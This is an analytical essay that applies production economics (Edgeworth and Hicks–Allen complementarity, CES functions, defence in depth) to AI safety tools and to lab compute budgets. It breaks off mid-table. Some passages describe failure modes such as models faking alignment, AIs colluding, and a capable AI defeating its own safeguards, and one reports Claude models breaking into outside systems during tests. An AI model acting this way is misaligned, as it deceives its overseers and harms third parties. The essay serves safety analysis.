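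$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial P}\,dP + \frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\,dI = 0$$

Both marginal values are positive, so $dP$ and $dI$ must have opposite signs. The Leontief case is the limit, in which neither amount changes.

The same two inputs are usually Edgeworth complements as well. Suppose that doubling both tools doubles safety (constant returns to scale). The marginal value of interpretability then depends only on the ratio of the two tools, so adding preference optimisation affects it in the same way as cutting back interpretability. If interpretability has diminishing returns, cutting it back raises its marginal value, so adding preference optimisation does too. Stern states the general result that when there are only two inputs, they must be Edgeworth complements, and at fixed output they must be either substitutes or not substitutable at all. The same pair of tools can therefore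 be substitutes under one definition and complements under the other.

Safety may not have constant returns, since no amount of work can prevent more than all of the harm. The example of remaining harm is an exception to Stern's tentative suggestion, in a footnote, that a producer with two Edgeworth substitutes would end up using only one of them. The example's isoquants are the same curves as in the Cobb–Douglas case, so a developer would use both tools, even though each lowers how much harm the other can prevent.

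### Three or more inputs

Real developers also use text monitors, human reviewers, filters on training data and limits on who can use a model. With three or more tools, two can be complements even with safety held fixed, because the developer can use more of both and less of a third.

Suppose a company can repair flaws in its model or pay reviewers to catch bad answers before they reach users. Each repair takes one circuit-level investigation to find the cause and one batch of preference data to correct it. Let safety be $\sqrt{RH}$, where $R$ is the number of repairs and $H$ the number of months of human review, and let the company's target be 60. An investigation costs \$8,000 and a batch of preference data \$1,000, so a repair costs \$9,000. A month of review also costs \$9,000, so the cheapest plan is 60 of each. Then better software cuts the cost of an investigation to \$3,000.

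| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one repair | \$9,000 | \$4,000 |
| Circuit-level investigations | 60 | 90 |
| Batches of preference data | 60 | 90 |
| Months of human review | 60 | 40 |
| Safety | 60 | 60 |
| Total cost | \$1,080,000 | \$720,000 |

Cheaper interpretability led the company to do 50% more preference optimisation and use fewer reviewer hours, with no change in safety. In Hicks and Allen's terms, substitution requires the use of some other good to fall, and here that was a third good, the reviewers' hours.

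Hicks and Allen show that, given consistent preferences, a good cannot complement every other good, and at most one pair among three goods can be complements. If interpretability and preference optimisation are complements at fixed safety, human review must be a substitute for each. The claim that every safety method complements every other therefore cannot be true in Hicks and Allen's sense, though it can be true in Edgeworth's.

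Stern shows that the same data can classify two inputs as complements or substitutes, depending on the definition. He calculated all ten elasticities from a classic dataset on capital, labour, energy and materials. With output fixed, capital and energy were complements, meaning that firms use less capital when energy becomes more expensive. When output could also vary, they were substitutes. A third measure, which holds the quantities of labour and materials constant, gave an elasticity of substitution of 0.28, meaning that capital and energy can replace each other, but not easily.

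Having more inputs also makes $\sigma$ harder to measure. Many economists have relied on a version known as the Allen–Uzawa elasticity. Blackorby, Primont and Russell (2007), in *The Morishima Gross Elasticity of Substitution*, criticise it with an example that carries over easily to safety. Let preference optimisation and interpretability combine by the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights, and let each unit of the combination require one unit of outside testing. A developer facing any set of prices will spend equal amounts on preference optimisation and interpretability, so $\sigma$ between them ought to be 1. The Allen–Uzawa formula gives

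$$1 + \frac{w_T}{2\sqrt{w_P\,w_I}}$$

where $w_T$, $w_P$ and $w_I$ are the prices of testing, preference optimisation and interpretability. If the last two cost 1 each and the price of testing rises from 2 to 20, the result jumps from 2 to 11. The developer's choice between preference optimisation and interpretability has not changed at all. Blackorby and colleagues prefer the Morishima elasticity, which stays at 1 in this example. It has a complication of its own: with three or more inputs, its value can depend on which of the two prices changed. Stern objects to naming any version the true one, and points out that the Morishima elasticity was never meant to sort inputs into complements and substitutes.

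### A shared budget does not make tools substitutes

So far we have discussed how tools combine to produce safety. Whether they compete for a resource is a separate question about the supply of that resource. Milgrom and Roberts separate the two mathematically, with one condition on the payoff from a set of choices and another on which choices are possible.

Suppose a company has \$100 million to spend and a unit of either tool costs \$1 million. It could buy 80 units of preference optimisation and 20 of interpretability, or 75 and 25. It cannot take the larger figure from each plan, because 80 and 25 would cost \$105 million. In Milgrom and Roberts's terms, the affordable plans do not form a sublattice, which is a set that contains, for any two of its plans, both the combination of the larger figures and the combination of the smaller ones. When the possible choices form a sublattice, doing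 more of one thing never prevents a company from doing more of another, but under a binding budget, buying more of one tool always means buying less of the other. This argument doesn't use the formula for safety, so the tools could still be complements or substitutes in any other sense.

The Leontief function makes the separation clearest. Suppose the company's rule is that every release needs four rounds of preference training and one interpretability audit, each costing \$1 million:

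$$\text{releases} = \min\left(\frac{P}{4},\, I\right)$$

With \$100 million, the company can pay for 80 rounds of training and 20 audits, enough for 20 releases. If it moves \$5 million from audits to training, it has 85 rounds and 15 audits, enough for only 15 releases, so the extra training is wasted. Audits and training can never replace each other, but every dollar spent on one is unavailable for the other. Similarly, the brain scans in Amodei's comparison do not cure patients, but a hospital still has to pay for them.

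This example weakens the objection's second premise, that comparing shares makes sense only between rivals for the same job. Audits take exactly 20% of the company's spending, which an accountant could confirm. The example is also a problem for the reply, which concludes that shares reflect a real choice by the developer. Here the company chooses only how many releases to make. Its release rule and the two prices determine the 20%, so we can't infer from that share how the company weighs one tool against the other.

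With a fixed budget, preference optimisation can grow while interpretability shrinks, or the reverse, even if the two are Edgeworth complements. According to Milgrom and Roberts, a change that favours one of several Edgeworth complements leads to more of all of them when the possible choices form a sublattice. The choices available under a fixed budget do not form one, so the result does not apply.

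### What happens when interpretability becomes cheaper

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function makes it possible to work out how far each tool grows or shrinks. It includes the earlier formulas as special cases:

$$S = \left(a P^{\rho} + (1-a) I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The weight $a$ sets the relative importance of the two tools, and $\rho$ sets how easily one can replace the other. The formula approaches Cobb–Douglas as $\sigma$ approaches 1 and Leontief as $\sigma$ approaches 0. For every finite $\sigma$ above zero, the two tools are Edgeworth complements on this measure of safety.

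A developer gets the most safety for its money when the last dollar spent on each tool adds the same amount. Setting the ratio of marginal values equal to the ratio of prices gives

$$\frac{I}{P} \propto \left(\frac{p_I}{p_P}\right)^{-\sigma}$$

where $p_I$ and $p_P$ are the two prices. Spending is quantity times price, so multiplying both sides by $p_I/p_P$ gives the ratio of spending:

$$\frac{\text{spending on } I}{\text{spending on } P} \propto \left(\frac{p_I}{p_P}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

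Blackorby and colleagues derive the general form of this rule, in which a 1% rise in the price ratio changes the spending ratio by $1-\sigma$ percent. A tool that gets cheaper gains share of spending when $\sigma$ is above 1 and loses share when $\sigma$ is below 1, because in the latter case the developer does not buy enough extra units to make up for the lower price.

Suppose interpretability starts at 20% of spending and its price falls tenfold, while the price of preference optimisation stays the same. The initial spending ratio is 20/80, or 0.25, and the new ratio is $0.25 \times 0.1^{1-\sigma}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ this is about 0.079, so interpretability's share of spending falls to about 7%. The table shows the results for four values of $\sigma$, with a budget of 100 and both tools initially costing 1 per unit.

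| | Interpretability's share of spending | Use of interpretability, budget fixed | Use of preference optimisation, budget fixed | Use of preference optimisation, safety fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price fall | 20% | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| $\sigma = 0$ (Leontief) | 2% | 24 | 98 | 80 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 7% | 73 | 93 | 69 |
| $\sigma = 1$ (Cobb–Douglas) | 20% | 200 | 80 | 50 |
| $\sigma = 2$ | 71% | 714 | 29 | 10 |

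With a fixed budget, the use of interpretability rises in every row. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the developer uses almost four times as much of it as before, although interpretability's share of spending has dropped by nearly two thirds. If each unit covers running a probe on a million conversations, the company now checks 73 million conversations instead of 20 million, even though a journalist who saw only the accounts might report that it was abandoning interpretability.

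The row for $\sigma = 0.5$ also shows that the definitions can classify the tools differently, although the tools compete for the same money in both cases. If the company keeps safety fixed, it cuts preference optimisation from 80 units to 69, which makes the tools substitutes, but if it keeps its budget fixed, it raises preference optimisation to 93, which makes them complements.

Hicks and Allen explain the difference by splitting the response to a price fall into two parts. The buyer replaces other things with the cheaper good, and also has money left over to spend on everything. For a small fall of 1% in the price of interpretability, their formulas give:

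- a rise in the use of interpretability of $s\,\eta_I + (1-s)\,\sigma$ percent
- a change in the use of preference optimisation of $s\,(\eta_P - \sigma)$ percent

Here $s$ is interpretability's share of spending, and $\eta_I$ and $\eta_P$ are the percentages by which the developer would increase its use of interpretability and preference optimisation if its budget grew by 1%. In the CES function both are 1. With $s = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a 1% fall in the price of interpretability raises the use of interpretability by 0.6% and of preference optimisation by 0.1%. With $\sigma = 2$, the same fall raises the use of interpretability by 1.8% and lowers that of preference optimisation by 0.2%. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the use of preference optimisation rises because the money saved on interpretability increases it by more than the switch to interpretability reduces it.

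A company could in principle use a tool less when its price falls. Hicks and Allen discuss very poor households, who might buy less bread when it gets cheaper because they can then afford better food. The safety equivalent would be a crude filter that takes up much of a small company's budget, and that the company would drop if it had more money. The CES function rules this out, because a larger budget always increases the use of both tools in proportion.

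The prices in the example are invented and don't estimate the real cost of running probes. $\sigma$ also probably differs between jobs. It should be high for changing how a model answers, because a developer can switch fairly easily between steering and fine-tuning. It should be close to zero for a release that needs both a trained model and an audit of its internals. A fall in the price of interpretability could therefore raise interpretability's share of a company's spending on shaping behaviour and, in the same year, reduce its share of the cost of a release.

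## Layered protection: tools that catch each other's failures

Developers often describe their safety methods as layers, meaning that all of them must fail before harm occurs. One layer is refusal training, which uses preference optimisation to teach a model to decline harmful requests. Another is a probe that blocks replies. The user in the ransomware example gets the program only if both fail.

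Engineers call this approach defence in depth. Dung and Mai explain it with the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each layer is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. They contrast it with an older hope of finding one technique that is reliable enough on its own. They also note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI now both appeal to defence in depth in their published plans.

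People who call layers complementary usually mean that each catches some of what the others miss. Layers can do this and still be Edgeworth substitutes, meaning that strengthening one lowers the value of strengthening another. Most layers are substitutes in this sense, but advice on layering seldom considers this. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

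### What a stronger layer is worth

Let $p$ be the fraction of harmful requests that get past refusal training, and $q$ the fraction that the probe misses. If the two layers fail independently, the fraction of harmful requests that succeed is

$$R = p\,q$$

Suppose better training halves $p$, from 10% to 5%. With no probe, this prevents 5 successful requests in every 100. With a probe that misses only 10%, it prevents 0.5, because the probe would have stopped the other 4.5 anyway. In symbols, let $a = 1-p$ and $b = 1-q$ be the fractions that each layer stops. Safety is then $S = 1-(1-a)(1-b)$, and

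$$\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial a\,\partial b} = -1$$

The sign is negative regardless of how good the layers are, but it depends on how safety is measured. Hicks and Allen warned of the same problem with measures of consumers' satisfaction.

| Measure | Effect of halving $p$ without the probe | Effect with a probe that misses 10% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeed | Down 5 points (10% to 5%) | Down 0.5 points (1% to 0.5%) | Substitutes |
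| Proportional change in risk | Down by half | Down by half | Neutral |
| Average number of attempts per success | Up by 10 (10 to 20) | Up by 100 (100 to 200) | Complements |

The middle row uses the logarithmic scale. Since $\ln R = \ln p + \ln q$, halving $p$ lowers $\ln R$ by $\ln 2$ whatever the value of $q$.

In one simulation of network security, the conclusion depends on how improvement is measured. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) assumes that AI catches 30% of the attacks each layer had been missing. Upgrading a single-layer system raised detection by 11.5 percentage points and cut missed attacks by 30%. Upgrading every layer of a three-layer system raised detection by only 3.2 points but cut missed attacks by 66%. The paper concludes that AI helps most where extra layers have stopped adding much, which is true of the proportional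 cut in missed attacks but not of the percentage-point gain in detection.

For a harm such as fraud, where every successful request may create another victim, the first row of the table is the natural measure. A single success could be enough for a catastrophe such as a biological attack. What matters then is the chance that at least one attempt gets through. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, gives a formula for $N$ independent attackers, which for two layers becomes

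$$1-(1-pq)^N$$

Suppose 1,000 people try. Without a second layer, at least one of them is almost certain to succeed whether $p$ is 10% or 5%, so the better training makes almost no difference. If a second layer misses one request in 1,000, the same training lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 9.5% to 4.9%, so here the layers are complements. They become substitutes again once the expected number of successes, $Npq$, falls below about one, because little risk is left for further improvements to remove.

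### Dividing a budget between layers

A developer may still want both layers when they are substitutes. Suppose it spends $x$ on refusal training and $y$ on the probe, out of a fixed budget. Minimising $p(x)\,q(y)$ is the same as minimising $\ln p(x) + \ln q(y)$. If the best plan includes both layers, moving a dollar from one to the other must bring no gain, which requires

$$-\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)} = -\frac{q'(y)}{q(y)}$$

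Each side is the proportional fall in a layer's failure rate per extra dollar. The developer should spend each extra dollar on the layer where this fall is larger, until the two are equal.

Suppose \$1 million could reduce either the failure rate of refusal training from 10% to 8% or that of the probe from 2% to 1.5%. The money is better spent on the probe, which would cut the overall risk by a quarter, from 0.2% to 0.15%. Spending it on refusal training would cut the risk by a fifth, to 0.16%, even though that failure rate would fall by more percentage points.

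Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the same rule to preventing a catastrophe, responding to it and surviving it. They suggest asking which layer's failure probability can be halved the most times. Spending on a layer that almost always fails may be a bad choice, because reducing its failure probability from near 100% to 50% can be very hard. For example, they doubt that much could keep the damage from a large asteroid impact from becoming global, and would rather fund asteroid deflection and secure food supplies. If every layer has a decent chance of working and the budget is large enough, diminishing returns usually justify spending on all of them.

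Without diminishing returns, the rule can put all spending into one layer. If each halving of $p$ always costs \$1 million and each halving of $q$ always costs \$2 million, the developer should spend nothing on the probe. The layers are then perfect substitutes at fixed safety. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* likewise finds that when a system's reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, whoever has the lowest cost should do all the work. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also has an all-or-nothing result in a model where a defender splits a budget between detecting attacks and preventing them. Above a certain level of attacker capability, the defender should spend nothing on detection, partly because detection in that model can make the worst losses more likely.

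Diminishing returns also limit how much is worth spending in total. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) shows that if each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it, the best security budget is at most 37% of the loss the defender would expect with no protection. The paper models companies protecting their own networks, so the expected loss would have to include harm to outsiders before the limit could apply to AI safety.

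### When one weak point is enough

The product rule applies only if an attacker has to beat every layer. Suppose a company offers a model on its website, behind a probe, and also as a download protected only by refusal training. An attacker can choose the easier route. Varian compares such weakest-link systems to a city wall of uneven height, whose lowest point determines whether the city holds.

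If attacks succeed 10% of the time on each route, halving the rate on the website alone doesn't reduce successful attacks, because attackers will use the download instead. Halving both rates prevents 5 successes per 100 attempts. The two protections are Edgeworth complements, and the company should spend on the weaker route until the failure rates are equal. In Varian's model, the best plan requires equal effort on every link, so reliability costs more than it would if one contributor's effort could replace another's.

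Adding a human reviewer can make a layered system miss more real threats. In another part of their simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues had analysts check security alerts and dismiss the ones they thought were false. When the analysts checked every alert instead of 12% of them, false alarms fell from 12.6% to 0.7%. Detection also fell, from 97% to 89%, because the analysts wrongly dismissed a tenth of the real attacks. A company that lets staff overrule a probe faces the same trade-off.

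### Dung and Mai's seven techniques

Everything so far has assumed that layers fail independently, and Dung and Mai show how much depends on this assumption. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, they all fail at once in one of 10 billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail at once 10% of the time, and the nine extra techniques add nothing. A single technique with a 1% failure rate would then fail a tenth as often as all ten combined.

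Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques against seven failure modes to find out how much the techniques' failures overlap. A failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. They judged each of the 49 combinations using arguments and published research, without running experiments. The table gives their verdicts for the three techniques closest to this dispute. They use "representation engineering" to mean methods that find and alter concepts in a model's activations, including steering.

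| Condition | RLHF may fail | RLAIF may fail | Representation engineering may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety | No | No | No |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early on to pretend to be aligned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | No |
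| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The other techniques were weak-to-strong generalisation (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model), debate between AIs before a human judge, iterated amplification (a human splits hard tasks among weaker AIs), and Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world without pursuing goals. Weak-to-strong generalisation has exactly the same failure modes as RLAIF, and all but one of them also threaten RLHF. A company that relied on all three would have much less protection than the number of methods suggests.

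Representation engineering adds more, since it covers three conditions that threaten RLHF, but the two conditions that defeat it also defeat RLHF. A model that learned to fake good behaviour before its alignment training might fool both human raters and researchers who study its activations. Dung and Mai omit dangerous generalisation from representation engineering's list of failure conditions at one point in their discussion, but include it in their table and detailed argument. They worry that using representation engineering in training could teach a model to deceive more effectively.

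Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and a yes-or-no table cannot show how often two methods fail on the same request. They also exclude monitoring, so their conclusion about representation engineering does not apply to a probe that screens live conversations.

### Correlated failures and a second tool

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that face the same inputs:

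$$R = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the layers' failures. Suppose refusal training and a probe each miss 10% of harmful requests.

| Correlation | Requests that get past both layers | What adding the probe prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 10% | Nothing |

With a correlation of 0.5, the probe cuts the remaining risk by 45%, compared with 90% on its own. The layers are therefore substitutes even on the proportional scale, where independent layers are neutral. A probe that misses 40% of harmful requests could be a better use of resources if its failures were independent of refusal training's, because the remaining risk would be only 4%. This supports Dung and Mai's advice to favour techniques that fail under different conditions. It also means that developers should test a new probe on requests that have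 already got past refusal training.

The little evidence available suggests that similar tools rarely fail independently. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied checks on AI agents' actions. Pairs of AI judges let through several times as many dangerous actions as they would have if their failures were independent, while one judge combined with a fixed list of text-matching rules let through close to the number expected under independence. A check's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to the others. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of seven safeguards, two of them probes, and found that these did not fail independently either. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get past any defence. Neither study included preference optimisation as a layer, so we can still only guess how correlated the failures of refusal training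 and probes are.

In Lohn's model, a defender can reach the same level of risk with many weak defences or a few strong ones, but adding defences becomes a poorer substitute for improving them as their failures become more correlated.

In the extreme case, a highly capable AI tries to defeat its own safeguards. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) concedes that such a system might break all of them at once, which would push the correlation between their failures towards 1, but argues that the system would not know exactly which protections its developers had in place. That argument is weaker if the developers have published their methods and the system has read them.

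People can make layers fail together too. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding people to check the same operation can make a system less reliable, because each of them relies on the others. A training team that expects a probe to catch its mistakes might likewise test its own work less carefully.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Unlike refusal training or a probe, an audit cannot stop harm on its own, because somebody has to act on the flaws it finds. But developers can't target a correction at a flaw that nobody has noticed.

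Suppose a model has 20 hidden flaws. An audit finds a fraction $d$ of them, and further training corrects a fraction $f$ of those, so the developer removes $20\,d f$ flaws. The cross-partial derivative is positive (20), so auditing and corrective training are Edgeworth complements. If the audit finds 10% of the flaws, training that corrects all the flaws found instead of half removes one more flaw. If the audit finds 50%, the same improvement in training removes five more. The proportional gain is also larger in the second case, where the better training cuts the remaining flaws by a third (from 15 to 10), compared with about 5% in the first (from 19 to 18).

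One protection can also help another by passing on information. *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (2022) describes an outer ring of sensors that may stop few intruders but helps the inner ring adapt to the current threat. In the hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues, the monitor similarly gave the model information it had learned to use.

Preference optimisation can complement interpretability after an audit, but it can also substitute for interpretability if it is done first. Broad training before the audit can remove flaws that nobody has identified. If it removes half of the 20 flaws, an audit that finds 50% of the remainder will find five instead of ten.

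Anthropic's recent work contains several parts of this loop. In a post about safety training, Anthropic describes alignment failures in its Claude 4 models. At first, the company did not know what caused them or which remedies would work beyond the situations it had tested. It revised its training data, reward signals and training environments, and reports much better alignment in models since Claude Opus 4.5. The post's main example is agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions while carrying out a task. Developers can detect this from behaviour alone, so the case supports auditing in general more than it supports interpretability.

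In a project that Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures through training. To reduce sycophancy, they steered the model away from flattering patterns while it wrote answers, which gave them cleaner training examples than the usual method of prompting. An interpretability tool made training more effective here, although the researchers had told the agents which failures to work on. The 2025 exercise in which teams at Anthropic hunted for a planted flaw focused on finding the problem rather than fixing it.

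The loop may also run from one model to the next. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic assessed the safety of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, using its tool for translating activations into text. According to the model's system card, Anthropic will use the findings to inform later releases and their safeguards. None of these accounts compares the benefit of corrective training with and without an interpretability audit, so they illustrate the loop but don't measure how much its parts complement each other.

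A review that Anthropic published in September 2026 shows how the loop can break down. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and audits before release had not indicated misalignment that severe. Anthropic searched the training of one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, for the source of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Such reasoning had still become less common over successive models, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to updated training environments. If that is right, broad improvements in training reduced the problem without a full diagnosis.

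Even a successful loop of auditing and training leaves the flaws that the audit misses. If an audit finds 10 of a model's 20 flaws and training corrects all 10, running the same audit again will find nothing, although 10 flaws remain. To find them, the developer needs an audit that misses different flaws.

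## Researcher time and research compute as shared budgets

An audit and the training that corrects the flaws it finds both need researchers and computing power. The reply to the objection begins with the claim that if preference optimisation and interpretability draw on the same limited supply, more of one means less of the other.

Many other projects use the same supply, so extra compute for interpretability need not come from preference optimisation. A developer that gives its interpretability team another thousand chips could take them from training its next model or from serving customers, without reducing preference optimisation's share.

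Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, all in use. Interpretability has 2, preference optimisation has 8 and everything else has 90. The company decides to give interpretability one more unit.

| Where the extra unit comes from | What preference optimisation loses |
|---|---|
| The company holds the total for the two techniques at 10 | 1 unit |
| It cuts every other project in proportion | 0.08 units |
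| It slows the training of its next model | Nothing |

Compute is a limiting factor in every row. How the company sets its budgets determines whether the two techniques compete mainly with each other or mainly with capability work and customers.

### One pool of compute

The most detailed public account of such a pool is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes this passage and notes another, in which the company states that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. If so, the limit on compute is binding, and the reply depends on this.

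Anthropic can't quickly solve this by buying more compute. The filing describes the market for compute as "intensely competitive". Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that compute is the company's largest operating expense, at \$5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic buys most of it under multi-year commitments, well before it uses the chips, so over a few months a team that wants more compute usually has to get it from another team.

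The total compute budget can grow severalfold over a year or two. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost \$10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with \$433 million in all of 2023. At 4x per year, spending doubles every six months. An interpretability team could therefore double its compute in half a year without increasing its share or taking chips from other teams, though the teams would still compete for new chips.

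The chips in the pool are also not fully interchangeable. They come from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Forlini reports that Anthropic needed years of investment to build the software that assigns work among them. Anthropic also warns investors that it may be left with unsuitable infrastructure if its needs change.

Research and development takes most of Anthropic's compute. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was \$8.9 billion, of which less than a third went to serving customers. Gan calculates from the same accounts that paying customers received at most 27%, down from at most 38% in 2025. The rest covers research, free users and the company's own use of its models.

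### Safety's 6% of research compute

In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

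A classifier assigned the labels. Park (2026), in the Korean-language summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, says that to check the result, an outsider would need published definitions of the categories and a chance to rerun the classifier on a random sample of the work. The definitions matter because the figure will be higher if "safety" includes all training that makes a model refuse harmful requests than if it includes only research projects with safety as their main aim.

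Park and EconoTimes disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Park gives it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research, which would be twice safety's 6% share of all research compute. EconoTimes gives it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-led research, in which case it does not concern safety. Both accounts give the same 6% figure.

One week is a short sample. Suppose safety always uses 6 units of compute and other research uses 94. When a large training run ends and other research drops to 54 units, safety's share rises to 10%, although the safety teams have no more compute than before. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down.

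Outsiders may find it easier to check how much compute a company used than what the company used it for. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026) and plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Evaluators with this access may still be unable to publish what they find. METR saw a good deal of internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

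If the July week cost as much as an average week in the second quarter and 73% of the spending went to research, safety's 6% would be about \$19 million, or 4% of all the company's compute for the week. The real amount could be higher because spending was growing, or lower because the 73% includes free users and internal use.

Safety's small share of research compute affects how much interpretability competes with other safety work. Suppose safety gets 6% of research compute, interpretability gets a third of that, and the company wants to double interpretability's share. If the extra compute has to come from the rest of the safety budget, other safety work loses half its compute. If it comes from research outside safety, that research loses about 2%. In this example, nearly all the competition between interpretability and other safety work results from fixing the safety budget.

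### Preference optimisation as product work

Much preference optimisation may fall outside the 6%. The training that teaches a model to decline a request for ransomware also teaches it to follow instructions and write clear answers, which customers pay for, so a company with no interest in safety would still do a lot of it.

Suppose a company spends \$100 million a year on preference training, and \$90 million of that would pay for itself through better products. Interpretability and preference training then compete for only the other \$10 million as safety money. To take anything from the \$90 million, the interpretability team would have to persuade the company to accept a worse product. So even if preference training receives far more money than interpretability, the two may compete over only a small part of it.

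Under proposals for regulating compute, companies would record this difference in their compute accounts. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log every computing job with its owner, chips, code and data. AI and human classifiers would sort the jobs, the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen count compute as "capabilities" if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They don't classify preference optimisation or interpretability, but their definitions suggest the following.

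| Work | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Preference training of a production model | Capabilities research and development |
| Circuit-level analysis of an existing model | Non-capabilities research and development |
| A monitor that checks customers' requests for misuse | Safeguard classifiers |

In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, which uses made-up figures, these categories have 64%, 4% and 4% of the company's compute. A company that moved chips from preference training to circuit-level analysis would report more safety work under this scheme, even if its models became less safe as a result.

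In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) deliberately choose to count some harmless work as capabilities rather than miss work that speeds up AI progress, because companies would have a motive to relabel their projects. They acknowledge that their definition is an imperfect guide to what improves capabilities. It is an even weaker guide to how much each technique contributes to production alignment.

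Interpretability may also start to pay for itself. In the hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues, rewards from probes cost about a ninetieth of the estimated price of using a large model as the judge. A product team might adopt probes for that saving alone, and the safety budget would then no longer have to cover their cost either.

### Gan's model of who pays for safety

If safety is to have more compute, somebody else has to have less. Gan models the choice between taking it from customers and taking it from capability research. The model covers a "takeoff period" of 18 months, from the first AI that fully automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. A single developer divides its compute $K$, which doubles every six months, into three shares:

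- capability research, $x$, which starts at 50%
- safety research, $s$, which starts at 5%
- customers, $i$, which start at 45%

These are shares of all compute. Safety's 5% is 9% of research compute (5 out of 55), so the model starts with relatively more safety work than Anthropic estimated for July.

Capability, $F$, grows at the rate

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK}$$

where $\phi(F)$ rises as better models speed up research. Because of the square root, halving capability research's share reduces its speed to 71%, not to half. It delays the end of the period by only about four months, since the developer has more chips by then.

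Safety research builds up knowledge, $S$:

$$\dot S = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

The constant $\sigma$ is the monthly rate of learning when safety has its initial 5% (it is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution). Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, because the developer also learns from the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns.

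The monthly hazard of losing control of AI is

$$\lambda = \big(h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\big)\,e^{-S}$$

Here $h(F)$ is the danger of spending time with an AI model of a given capability, and $k(F)$ is the danger of each increase in capability. Slowing down prolongs exposure to $h(F)$ but doesn't change the total danger from $k(F)$. Safety knowledge reduces both. If $H$ is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$, which is set at 75% for the initial shares.

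Suppose a regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the value they would have received from services during the period. In the model, this value rises with the square root of customers' compute, so their share of compute can fall from 45% to 35.2%. Capability research keeps its 50%, and safety's share rises to 14.8%. Nearly tripling safety's compute speeds up learning by only 36%, but the extra knowledge accumulates, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%.

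Using the compute early helps more, because knowledge gained at the start reduces every later hazard. In one of Gan's plans, safety gets 25.8% until capability is 30% of the way to its endpoint, then goes back to 5%. Customers lose the same amount overall, and the probability falls to 52%.

Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months. Safety knowledge then has longer to build up before the most dangerous models arrive, so taking a point from capability research reduces the hazard by 25% more than taking a point from customers. But customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research would free up when it finished.

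Which source reduces $H$ with less loss of customer services therefore depends on how much compute customers could use after the takeoff period. The table gives the reduction in $H$ per unit of customer services lost, starting from the plan that allocates 14.8% to safety.

| Customers' share after the period | Compute taken from customers | Compute taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
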